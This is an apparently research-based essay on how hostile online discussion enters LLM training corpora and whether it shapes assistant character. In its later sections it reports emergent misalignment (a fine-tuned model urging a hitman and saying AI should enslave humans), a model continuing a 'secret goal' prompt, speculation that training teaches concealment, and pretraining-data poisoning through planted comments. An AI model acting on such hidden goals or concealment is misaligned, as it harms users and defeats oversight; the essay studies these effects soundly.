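| Invented group | People | Comments each | Hostile share | Total comments | Hostile comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members | 970 | 10 | 1% | 9,700 | 97 |
| Prolific hostile members | 30 | 200 | 40% | 6,000 | 2,400 |
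| Whole forum | 1,000 | 15.7 (average) | 2.2% (average per person) | 15,700 | 2,497 |

If we work out the hostile share for each member and average the results, we get 2.2 percent. But 2,497 of the 15,700 comments are hostile, so a model trained on the forum would learn from text that is 15.9 percent hostile. Three percent of the members wrote 96 percent of the hostile comments. In general,

hostile share of the corpus = average hostile share per person + Cov(comments written, hostile share) / average comments written.

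Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when people who write more also tend to have a higher hostile share. In the example, the second term adds 13.7 percentage points. It would be zero if prolific members were no more hostile per comment than anyone else, however much they wrote. If all 1,000 members wrote ten comments each, the corpus would be 2.2 percent hostile.

The effect in the example is larger than it could plausibly be on Reddit. If the accounts that wrote a third of Reddit's comments were hostile 40 percent of the time, their hostile comments alone would make up 13 percent of all comments. The highest rate Avalle and colleagues found in a Reddit community was 9 percent.

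Some kinds of content are more concentrated. According to the University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026), 10 percent of users produce over 90 percent of political content online. Lee and colleagues cite research in which 1 percent of Reddit communities produced 74 percent of the platform's conflict. In a 2024 abstract that appears in beSpacific's *Small fraction of hyperactive social media users generates vast majority*, Claire Robertson, Kareena del Rosario and Jay Van Bavel compare social media to a funhouse mirror because the norms people encounter there are often more extreme than offline ones. A model trained on such text could learn that a view or tone is common when it comes from only a few people.

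### Rewards for outrage

Likes and shares may encourage people to express more anger. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Half of the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the other half about an airline passenger whom security staff had dragged off an overbooked plane. They used a classifier trained on 26,000 tweets to detect moral outrage, which they define as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish.

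When feedback on a user's outraged tweets doubled, the statistical model predicted 2 to 3 percent more outrage from that user on the next day they tweeted. The analysis controlled for how often people tweeted, their number of followers, their outrage over the past week and the feedback on their other tweets. The effect was smaller for people who had been on Twitter longer, who may have already learned what their audience liked. Feedback on negative tweets in general had a weaker effect among politically engaged users and no effect among the others.

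An outside event could still have made people angrier and their audiences more appreciative at the same time, so the researchers also ran two experiments with 240 people on a simulated version of Twitter. The results also supported the idea that positive feedback encourages outrage. People also took cues from those around them. In ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was more common, users' expressions of outrage depended less on feedback.

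Studies of what people share support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Hedrih (2025), in *Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media*, describes an analysis of nearly 3 million posts by news organizations and members of Congress, which found that people shared posts about the opposing side twice as often as posts about their own. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* cites an earlier finding that each moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with about 20 percent more retweets. Attempts to replicate that finding have had mixed success. Avalle and colleagues found that, among toxic comments, the more toxic ones didn't get more likes. Audiences may therefore reward indignation at opponents more than rude language.

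### Whether people sound angrier than they are

To call an angry post an exaggeration, we need to know how angry its author was. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) came close to measuring this. According to *People systematically overperceive the level of moral outrage expressed in political tweets* (Dolan, 2023), the researchers found tweets about contentious political topics soon after people posted them and messaged the writers within 15 minutes to ask how outraged they had felt while writing. Other people then read the tweets and judged how outraged the writers were. Across three studies with 333 writers and 650 readers, readers saw more outrage than the writers reported, but they didn't overestimate happiness in the same way.

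The gap has at least two possible explanations. Authors may exaggerate their outrage, or readers may expect political tweets to be angry and read outrage into fairly mild words. People who spent more time learning about politics on social media overestimated outrage more, which suggests that readers' expectations play a part. Brady told Dolan that exaggeration probably couldn't explain the whole effect, but that the studies weren't designed to separate the two causes. Authors may also have played down their anger when a researcher asked about it.

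*A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"* (Carriere, 2026) reanalyzed the original data and found that an error had duplicated some observations in the three field studies. Correcting it didn't change the conclusions. Because the reanalysis used the same tweets, it can't show whether the result holds for other topics or platforms.

A model is trained on the words alone, without a record of what the author felt. If authors exaggerate, it could learn to express mild annoyance in furious language. If readers misread the tweets instead, the tweets could accurately express what their authors felt, but those readers' angry replies could still end up in the corpus.

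### What engagement ranking promotes

Most large platforms choose which posts to show by predicting what users will engage with, for example by replying, sharing or lingering. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of this ranking with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had selected for each person, and also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets in random order.

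The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the chronological tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (calculated from the chronological tweets). Among political tweets the difference was 0.75. The selected tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Participants liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall (by 0.06), but they liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones (by 0.18). The algorithm was evidently predicting what people would react to, which in politics differed from what they said they wanted to see.

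When Milli and colleagues reranked the tweets by what participants said they wanted, anger and hostility fell. Nearly all of the drop in hostility came from fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the comparison covered only the top of each feed.

Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a later experiment in which Brady's team built its own ranking algorithms for Bluesky. For eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, 2,000 users saw one of three feeds. A feed ranked by predicted engagement contained roughly 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 percent more after it. A third feed, which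 gave less prominence to prolific posters and toxic posts, reduced outrage compared with the engagement feed, and after the election its users also enjoyed Bluesky more.

Engagement ranking can therefore make a conversation seem angrier than it is, even if every author is sincere, because it shows readers an angrier selection of posts. This is the best-supported form of exaggeration in this research. It would directly affect a language model only if the people assembling its corpus favored popular posts, since a collection of every public post would also include the quiet ones.

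Ranking could also change the corpus if people learned to write what the algorithm promotes. The Bluesky experiment found no significant change in what participants posted, liked or shared, but eight weeks may be too short, and many of them had probably already used other platforms with engagement ranking. Milli and colleagues point out that years of incentives to write what the algorithm promotes may already have made the chronological feed angrier.

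People may also overstate the role of algorithms. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) review research on misinformation and identify three common misperceptions, including the belief that algorithms are largely responsible for people's exposure to problematic content. People choose whom to follow, and both feed experiments measured only what ranking adds to a chronological feed.

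### Differences between countries and over time

The amount of hostility people encounter online also varies by country. Bor and colleagues surveyed people in 30 countries about how often, in the past 30 days, they had seen online hostility, from ridicule to harassment, directed at people like themselves. The average was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, with Sweden at 0.18 and Turkey highest at 0.46. A country one standard deviation more democratic than another scored 0.05 lower on average, and a country one standard deviation more economically unequal scored 0.03 higher. Poorer countries also had more hostility, but that association disappeared when the researchers controlled for democracy and inequality.

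Bor and colleagues suggest that people compete harder for status in unequal societies, and that some do so by intimidating others. In an exploratory analysis, they found that less democratic countries had more people driven by status and more young men, two groups that tend to be more hostile. The survey can't show that inequality or weak democracy causes online hostility, and the causation could run the other way. In a follow-up experiment that Dolan describes, people reported slightly more hostility after reading that the internet was highly toxic, so some of the differences between countries could reflect how much people hear about the problem.

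The survey counts encounters with hostility, which increase with time spent in political discussions as well as with the share of posts that are hostile. If the differences between countries extend to what people write, a corpus's hostility would depend on which countries its text came from. The United States contributes a great deal of English text, and Bor told Dolan that the US is "pretty typical for a high economic inequality country."

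Hostility also changes with the news. In *The event-driven nature of online political hostility*, Rasmussen and Petersen (2023) found that outside events drove all the major shifts in political hostility on Twitter during the 2020 American election year. Divisive events also drew in people who weren't usually hostile. A corpus with many posts from a political crisis could therefore make the people who wrote them seem angrier than they usually are.

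## How much online argument reaches the training data

Most of what people post online never becomes training text. A crawler has to find the page, other software has to extract the comment, and the page then has to pass several filters. In the best measurements of open corpora, comment sections and forums make up about 4 to 12 percent of the web text, depending on the filter. Only a minority of those comments are hostile, but in a corpus of trillions of tokens they still add up to a lot of text.

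### From web page to corpus

Pretraining datasets usually start from Common Crawl. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents for Olmo 3. Some sites block crawlers, so whole communities may be missing. Common Crawl also saves each page before any scripts run, so it misses comments that scripts load.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied security in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, but their figures also apply to ordinary comments. They scanned 181,857 pages from a recent crawl and found comments on 3.4 percent. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced the existing comments with test comments averaging about 37 words, then ran the pages through the tools used for Olmo 3. The last column of the table applies their rates to 100,000 crawled pages.

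| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The test comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | about 2,440 |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% | about 700 |
| The page is in English | 40.4% | about 280 |
| The page scores high enough for quality | 47.1% | about 130 |

About 0.13 percent of crawled pages therefore had comments that passed every step. Real comments passed the last three steps slightly more often than the test comments did, on 7.2 percent of pages rather than 5.5 percent.

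The 0.13 percent is a share of everything crawled, and most crawled pages without comments don't reach a corpus either. For Olmo 3, the rules and the language filter together kept 15.4 percent of all documents. In the test by Graf and colleagues, similar filters kept about 12 percent of the pages with comments. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the filters remove pages with comments at about the same rate as other pages.

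After text extraction, these filters keep or remove whole pages, including any comments on them. A sneering reply below a well-written article is therefore more likely to survive than a kind reply on a page full of spam. The test mostly covers comments under blog posts and articles, because 85 percent of the pages with comments used the blogging software WordPress. It provides weaker evidence about forums, where the discussion is the main content of the page.

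Graf and colleagues found that removing duplicate documents made no difference to their test comments, but on the full crawl it makes a large difference to how often a text appears. Ettinger and colleagues removed exact copies and then near-copies, which left a quarter of the documents that had passed the earlier filters. They also cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, roughly a long paragraph. A rant copied onto a hundred sites may therefore appear only once or a few times, so its popularity gives it little extra weight at this stage.

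### A quality filter modeled on Reddit explanations

The filter most likely to change the style of a corpus is the quality classifier. The best-known one comes from *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper that introduced the DCLM corpus. Its developers trained a simple model on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half random web pages. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-written instructions and answers, and from high-scoring posts on r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit community where people ask for simple explanations. The developers then kept the 10 percent of pages that the classifier scored highest.

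The filter was trained to favor text resembling either posts on a Reddit forum for explanations or a chatbot's answers. These examples were chosen because models trained on the text the filter selected did better on benchmarks than models trained on text chosen for its resemblance to Wikipedia or other conventional sources.

The filter selects partly for format. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the good examples are dominated by instructions and question-and-answer text rather than encyclopedic or book-style prose. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) found that many pages to which the same kind of classifier gave no chance of being good were well written and informative. The classifier may have learned to give low scores to news articles because they don't answer a question.

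The classifier works from words and short word sequences, so it can't detect whether an explanation is correct or a reply is fair. Reddit users' votes also helped choose the examples, so anything voters reward in an explanation, such as sounding certain, could raise a page's score. But the classifier gives higher scores to text that resembles a forum for explaining things to strangers, and such text is probably more patient than the average political thread.

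This preference has spread beyond DCLM. *GneissWeb* (2025) uses the same classifier alongside one of its own, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists DCLM as the source of the general web pages in OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained a new classifier on the same two kinds of good example, plus chatbot conversations. They discarded the lowest-scoring pages on each topic and repeated the highest-scoring ones up to seven times.

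### How much of the corpus is discussion

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful breakdown in *Organize the Web*. They sorted a cleaned Common Crawl corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 formats, using a small classifier that imitates the judgments of a much larger language model. They then applied two quality filters to the same corpus, one from DCLM and one from FineWeb-Edu, a subset of the FineWeb web corpus that favors pages with educational value.

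| Format | Before quality filtering | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Neutral reference articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Transcripts of speech | 2.5% | 1.7% | 5.1% |

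DCLM's filter increases the share of comment sections and forums by half, and FineWeb-Edu's nearly halves it. Both filters improve benchmark results, so a developer can choose either for reasons unrelated to tone, even though DCLM's leaves almost three times as much discussion in the data as FineWeb-Edu's.

Each page gets only one label, so the first row doesn't include all comments. A blog post with forty replies, for example, may count as a blog. Reddit threads belong in the first row, but social media has no separate category, so the share from any one platform is unknown. The last two columns only approximate the published DCLM and FineWeb-Edu corpora, because Wettig and colleagues applied the filters to their own data. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) uses a different classification and labels 6.5 percent of its English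 web data as interactive discussion, which is similar to the table's figure for unfiltered text.

These figures cover only the format of pages, so they don't show how civil the threads are. DCLM's filter may keep the more explanatory threads and drop the quarrels. When Wettig and colleagues reproduced only the filter's mix of topics and formats, choosing pages at random within each, they recovered 35 percent of its benchmark gain, compared with 84 percent for FineWeb-Edu. Much of the filter's effect must therefore come from choosing between pages of the same topic and format. But it also raises the share of text about politics from 7.9 to 12.4 percent, and much of the research on online hostility draws its examples from political discussion.

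Ettinger and colleagues sorted the web pages in Dolma 3, Olmo 3's corpus, by topic but not by format, so the description of the corpus does not include an equivalent figure. Web pages supply 76.1 percent of the tokens. Academic documents and code make up most of the rest, and there is no separate social media source. If the web pages contain the same share of discussion that Wettig and colleagues found before filtering or after DCLM's filter, comment sections and forums account for about 6 to 9 percent of the whole corpus. The true figure could be lower or higher because Ettinger and colleagues gave extra weight to science and software.

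Reddit text also enters Olmo 3's training data during midtraining, where 5.9 percent of the tokens come from posts and comments in academically relevant Reddit communities that a language model rewrote as multiple-choice questions. Such rewriting probably removes most of the tone but can leave the content. When Graf and colleagues tested machine rewriting on planted claims about companies and products, about two thirds of the claims survived.

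Combining these shares with the platform data gives a rough upper estimate of openly hostile comments. In most of the collections that Avalle and colleagues scored, fewer than one comment in ten was toxic. If a tenth of discussion text were toxic, that toxic text would make up 0.8 percent of the web text before quality filtering and 1.2 percent after DCLM's filter. The real share is probably lower, because much online discussion is about cars, software or gardening. But even half a percent of Dolma 3's web text would be more than 20 billion tokens, about nine times as much as the corpus takes from Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

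This estimate covers only rudeness that a classifier can detect in comments. It leaves out polite contempt, uncharitable readings and exaggeration, all of which also appear in blogs, reviews and opinion columns. Blogs make up much more of the corpus than forums do, and I know of no reason to think bloggers exaggerate less than commenters.

### Toxic text in GPT-2's corpus and its successors

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) examined the corpus behind GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. OpenAI had gathered about eight million documents by following links posted on Reddit, so the corpus consisted largely of the pages Reddit users shared rather than their arguments about them.

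Gehman and colleagues scored the documents with Perspective API and counted those at 0.5 or above as toxic. The share was 2.1 percent in an open imitation of OpenAI's corpus and 4.3 percent in the corpus itself, even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive Reddit communities. At least 63,000 documents in OpenAI's corpus had also appeared in communities that Reddit banned or "quarantined" (restricted access to). Among news articles whose outlets had reliability ratings, at least 12 percent came from outlets with low or mixed reliability, and less reliable outlets tended to publish more toxic text.

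These percentages are of whole documents, many of them articles, so they aren't comparable with rates for comments. They do show that hostile language can enter a corpus through professional or semi-professional writing, so removing every forum would not have removed it.

Developers of later corpora changed the source of the text more than they targeted hostility. The developers of DCLM and Olmo 3 started from the general crawl instead of Reddit links, and used rules and classifiers to pick out good pages. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues also blocked addresses associated with spam and adult content. Neither their main account of preparing web pages nor the one in *DataComp-LM* includes a step for removing toxic text, so any reduction in hostility would be a side effect of selecting for quality.

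Gehman and colleagues warned that filtering text by Perspective API's toxicity scores could remove writing by African Americans, because the classifier tends to overrate the toxicity of their dialect. They were also uneasy about treating Reddit votes as a sign of quality, since Reddit's users are disproportionately male. DCLM also relies on those votes, though less heavily, by using high-scoring Reddit posts.

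### The shortage of live speech

People who worry about disinhibited text compare it with in-person talk, which is rare in these corpora. Wettig and colleagues put transcripts at 2.5 percent of the crawl before quality filtering, but their category includes newspaper interviews, court hearings, films, podcasts, lectures and speeches. Much of this is scripted, edited or prepared, and the speakers usually know they have an audience. HPLT's label for spoken text covers only 0.2 percent of its English data. *Register Always Matters* (2025) found 32 billion tokens of interviews and speeches in that corpus and 314 billion tokens of discussion forums.

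DCLM's filter doubles the share of transcripts, perhaps because conversation resembles questions and answers. Optimizing for benchmarks can instead reduce that share. When Wettig and colleagues searched for the mix of formats that would do best on two standard tests, one of knowledge and one of common sense, transcripts fell to 0.1 percent of the mix. Comment sections and forums stayed at 6.2 percent, so a developer who used that mix would keep most of the online discussion.

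*AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources* (2026), an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, argues more broadly that models learn from writing and scripted speech but have hardly any access to the unscripted conversations that make up most human language. If two people quarrel online and later make up by phone, only the quarrel leaves a permanent record. The essay compares this with surviving Latin, a tenth of which is by Cicero. His writing contains 70 percent of the surviving Roman uses of the word "republic," which may make Romans in general seem more devoted to the republic than they were.

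The argument about unrecorded conversations is strong, and the corpus figures support it. But the essay overstates its case in claiming that training data shows people "at our cruelest." Most of the training text is not argument, and reference works and manuals are more restrained than ordinary talk. The essay also treats online disinhibition as well established, although people in the surveys reported about as much hostility in person as online. Unrecorded conversations include family rows as well as reconciliations, so adding them all might not make the corpus gentler. It would still give models far more examples of people softening a remark when they see that it has hurt someone.

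Collecting such speech is difficult. According to the essay, at least one startup offers to pay people to record their phone calls for AI training, but doing this at scale would raise serious privacy concerns.

### What closed developers disclose

All of these measurements come from open corpora, but most people use models whose training data is private. The data can be private even when a model's weights are public. *DataComp-LM* lists Llama 3, Gemma and several others as models of this kind, and gives no training token count for three of them, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2 and Phi-3.

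Official training data summaries, such as Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5, list broad sources but not the proportions that matter here. Any licensed data they mention could include an entire discussion site that blocks crawlers. Graf and colleagues caution that the large laboratories' own crawlers may differ from Common Crawl in what they visit and how often, and that other filters may let through a different share of comments. A crawler that runs a page's scripts could capture comments that Common Crawl misses.

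Outsiders can learn a little about what a private corpus contains. Wettig and colleagues cite a 2024 method that infers the mix of data from the rules a model uses to split text into tokens. Such a method might reveal broad proportions, but it can't show whether a developer kept the calm threads or the angry ones. To find that out, outsiders would need the developer to publish a breakdown by format and tone, or to let someone else sample the data.

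## Why training text might or might not shape a model's character

A model can train on a lot of hostile writing without becoming hostile. It learns that people often insult each other in angry threads and that librarians usually answer questions about opening hours politely. The better it distinguishes these contexts, the less the insults in angry threads should affect what it writes elsewhere.

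### Predicting hostile people without copying them

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the underlying idea on an imaginary encyclopedia in which each article had a single author. Some authors believed one set of statements, some believed a different set, and the rest believed both, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 generated articles without author labels. The model kept the three types of author distinct, and about a third of the articles it produced fitted each type. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98 percent accuracy from the model's internal state partway through an article.

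We can therefore write the chance of a particular reply as a sum over the types of author who might be writing:

P(reply | context) = Σ P(author type | context) × P(reply | author type, context).

The first factor is the probability that this type of author is writing, given the text so far. The second is the probability that such an author would write this reply.

Suppose hostile authors wrote 20 percent of a corpus and 30 percent of their replies contain an insult, compared with 1 percent of everyone else's. If they make up only 1 percent of the likely authors of a polite assistant transcript, the chance of an insult in that transcript is 0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 1.3 percent.

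| Invented context | Chance that the author is hostile | Chance of an insult |
|---|---|---|
| Reply picked at random from the corpus | 20% | 6.8% |
| Angry thread | 90% | 27.1% |
| Polite assistant transcript | 1% | 1.3% |
| The same transcript after an angry message from the user | 9% | 3.7% |

The last row assumes that the angry message is ten times as likely in a conversation with a hostile author as in one without. It shows that a polite setting no longer protects the assistant once the conversation turns hostile.

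Changing the corpus has a small effect in this example. If hostile authors wrote 40 percent of the corpus instead of 20 percent, and the polite transcript were equally strong evidence that its author isn't hostile, the chance of an insult in the transcript would rise from 1.3 to 1.8 percent. If hostile authors wrote none of the corpus, the chance would fall to 1 percent.

However, this protection works only against habits that differ between types of author. If every type exaggerated in 10 percent of replies, a model that imitates a mix of them would exaggerate at the same rate in every context, including polite ones. Open insults are probably concentrated among certain authors and settings, but exaggeration may be more widely shared, since bloggers, advertisers and scientists all do it. A model could therefore learn to avoid insults but still exaggerate.

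Real models also identify authors less reliably than the formula assumes. Andreas notes that they sometimes contradict themselves within a single document, which wouldn't happen if they consistently represented a single coherent author. Still, the basic mechanism appears in models trained on real text. In a 2017 experiment that Andreas describes, a model was trained on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One unit in the model came to reflect whether the reviewer was pleased, and it predicted whether the rating was favorable with 92 percent accuracy. When the experimenters fixed that unit at a high value, the model wrote praise, and when they fixed it at a low value, the model wrote complaints.

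### Manners, views of people and views of AI

Online discourse could influence an assistant by at least three routes, and the formula describes only one of them well.

Most obviously, a model might copy a manner of writing from its training text, such as sneering or using needless superlatives. Context protects against this more than it does against other effects, because an assistant's transcript doesn't look like a flame war.

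Training text might also shape what a model expects of people. Suppose a user asks how to talk to a flatmate who has paid the rent late twice. People seldom start a thread about a flatmate who pays on time, so a model that learned about flatmates from forums might treat this one as a freeloader, and say so in a warm and courteous tone. The transcript's politeness does little to prevent this, since a polite author can also hold a low opinion of flatmates. Such uncharitable readings could arise without any hostile language, so a toxicity filter would not stop them. The next section describes experiments that train models on accounts of exploitative people.

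Finally, pretraining text might shape a model's character through what the model learns about AI systems. An assistant's developer trains it to identify as an AI, so text about AIs is relevant to how it should behave. Marks and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training included no examples of it doing so. Marks and colleagues also started a private reasoning passage for Claude Opus 4 with words about not revealing its "secret goal of," and the model continued with "making paperclips." That goal is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and they think it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded it.

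Online disinhibition could affect a model's character if people write about AI with more contempt or alarm than they feel. But a model can also learn about murderous computers from films and novels, whose writers had time to reconsider, and it can learn from the conversations with earlier chatbots that people post online.

### Choosing a character from the ones already learned

In Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, post-training selects the Assistant from characters learned in pretraining. They predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character, even in unrelated situations.

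The most striking evidence for this comes from Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on a small set of 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. But it also gave harmful answers to 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, up from 0 percent. It suggested that a user who had had enough of her husband hire a hitman, and it said that AI should enslave humans. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of harmful answers was about 50 percent. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

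According to the persona selection model, this result occurs because a malicious person is more likely than a conscientious one to slip a security hole into someone else's code without being asked, so training on such code makes the Assistant more malicious in general. One of Betley and colleagues' controls supports this explanation. They trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it, for example for a lesson on security. Supplying the code was then helpful, and the model didn't give harmful answers on other subjects.

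The effect also doesn't require a post-trained model. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model from Alibaba's Qwen family on the insecure code, and it gave misaligned answers more often than the post-trained version did. They had to embed their questions in the code of a web application to get usable answers, so the comparison is narrow. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found another link to pretraining. A pretrained model's internal activity as it processed each test question predicted how well aligned its answers would be after narrow fine-tuning.

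*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that researchers could detect emotional content as accurately from the internal activity of base models as from that of instruction-tuned ones. Post-training rearranged representations of emotional content that the base models already had.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They think it is too strong to say that post-training only gives a predictor new evidence about who is speaking. In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between two tasks, one the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. The post-trained model gave an 88 percent probability to the side that led to the preferred task and 1 percent to the other. The base model usually gave each side about 50 percent. A pure predictor would not favor either side, so post-training must have changed more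 than what the model writes as the Assistant.

Research has found that a small share of internal features, under 1 percent in one study, appear only in post-trained models. Features carried over from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look more favorable to the theory than it is. As developers do more post-training, they may also teach models more that doesn't come from any character in the corpus.

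The theory has a further gap when applied to disinhibited text. The theory is about which characters a model can draw on, and a model can probably learn what a bully is like as well from a corpus that is 1 percent hostile as from one that is 10 percent hostile. Whether the larger share makes the bully more likely to influence the Assistant depends on how strongly each character's odds before post-training affect the outcome.

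### A few bits against a great deal of training

That dispute arose in the comments on *the void* (2025), an essay by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist about the history and nature of the assistant character. In it, nostalgebraist suggests that public discussion of AI turning against people could help bring such behavior about, since later models learn from that discussion.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who comments under the name "evhub," agreed with most of the essay but disagreed on this point. Hubinger's toy model has only two personas, a good one and a bad one. More discussion of AI risk in the corpus might shift the balance between them by "a couple bits or so," whereas post-training applies orders of magnitude more pressure. Hubinger was writing about AI risk, but the argument would apply equally to rude forum posts.

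A bit here is a doubling of the odds. Suppose that after pretraining the odds are 99 to 1 in favor of the good persona. If hostile text shifts them two bits toward the bad one, they become 99 to 4, and the chance of the bad persona rises from 1 percent to 3.9 percent. Suppose also that each post-training example is twice as likely to come from the good persona as from the bad one, so that it shifts the odds one bit back toward the good one. After 20 examples, the odds are about 26 million to 1. Without the hostile text they would have been about 104 million to 1, but no user would notice the difference.

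Everything then depends on how well the examples distinguish the two personas:

| How much likelier an example is under the good persona | Bits per example | Examples needed to cancel two bits |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as likely | 1 | 2 |
| 1 percent likelier | 0.014 | About 140 |
| Equally likely | 0 | No number is enough |

Post-training uses far more than 140 examples, so even weak evidence would soon outweigh the effect of the corpus. The exception is the last row, where the bad persona would have given the same answers as the good one, or graders can't tell the difference. In that case, post-training doesn't change the odds set by pretraining. Graders can easily notice insults, but a habit of assuming slightly worse motives than the evidence supports is much harder to spot, especially in a helpful and well-written answer. The bits argument is therefore strong for open hostility and weaker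 for uncharitable reading. Post-training could even increase exaggeration, if graders prefer answers that sound confident.

Vivek Hebbar, another commenter, objected to the reasoning itself, worrying that training is "extremely non-Bayesian" and that arguments of this type therefore don't really work. Hebbar estimated that the power of post-training reduces the concern by a factor of two at best. The comment doesn't describe a mechanism, but one possibility is that the bad persona could remain available in situations that the training prompts didn't cover. A Bayesian calculation compares whole personas and lowers the odds of the bad one everywhere, whereas training makes small changes to a model's internal numbers until its answers to the training prompts score well, and then has little left to correct.

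Two other commenters thought post-training could make matters worse. One, janus, suggested that penalizing a model for mentioning an earlier chatbot's misbehavior might teach it to conceal what it had learned. The other, Jan Kulveit, imagined heavy training producing a persona "really fluent in doublethink." Sam Marks, who later coauthored the account of the persona selection model, was closer to Hubinger's view. He expected post-training to provide most of the assurance of good behavior.

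None of the commenters had measurements to settle the matter, and Hebbar proposed research on how "sticky" early biases are. The most direct test is to correct models after pretraining, and a later section covers experiments that do this.

### Character traits inside Olmo 3

Researchers can examine a model's internal representations to see when it forms those needed for a hostile character and whether post-training removes them. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A persona vector is the model's average activations when it writes with a certain trait, minus its average activations when it writes with the opposite trait. Researchers can test the vector by adding it to the activations while the model writes, a method called steering. If the text then shows more of the trait, the vector has captured something the model uses when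 it writes.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 17 versions of the smaller Olmo 3 model, saved at different points in its pretraining. They studied four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor. Because base models don't follow instructions, the researchers described a character named Alex, who was malicious in some descriptions and kind in others. They then had the model continue a sentence about Alex, for example one in which Alex finds a neighbor's lost wallet. Another language model scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait.

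Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining. The evil vector was close to its full strength after about 12 billion of the 5.9 trillion tokens, while the humor vector barely worked even at the end. Earlier versions of the model wrote too incoherently for the method to work, so the traits may have formed even sooner. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that the evil trait appears early because it is simple and common online, but they didn't test which texts were responsible.

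Vectors from early in pretraining also steered the finished model, so post-training had not erased or replaced them. Post-training did weaken their effect, but at different stages for different traits. The impolite vector's effect weakened when the model learned to imitate good answers, which are nearly always polite. The effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors weakened only in the next stage, when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. During pretraining, the evil and impolite vectors had changed in parallel, which may mean the model represents rudeness and malice in related ways.

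In a second model, Apertus, the vectors again appeared in the earliest version available, 1.4 percent of the way through pretraining. Most of them still steered the finished model, but the vectors for evil had almost no effect on it unless they came from late in pretraining. Whether hostile traits persist may therefore depend on the model or on how its developer trained it.

These results show that a model can represent malice, which is different from being inclined to it. A model needs some representation of rudeness to recognize a rude message, summarize a quarrel or refuse to write an insult. Without steering, the Olmo 3 base model's continuations of neutral prompts scored about 1.6 out of 100 for evil. Steering with the standard vector added about 13 points on average. The base model could write as a malicious character but seldom did when nothing in the prompt suggested one, as the author-type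 formula would predict.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume." *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) suggests this is too simple. It compared several models, including Olmo 3, before and after stages of training, and found that training could make a model more responsive to personas overall but less responsive to a particular attribute. Post-training might therefore suppress rudeness but leave suspicion almost unchanged.

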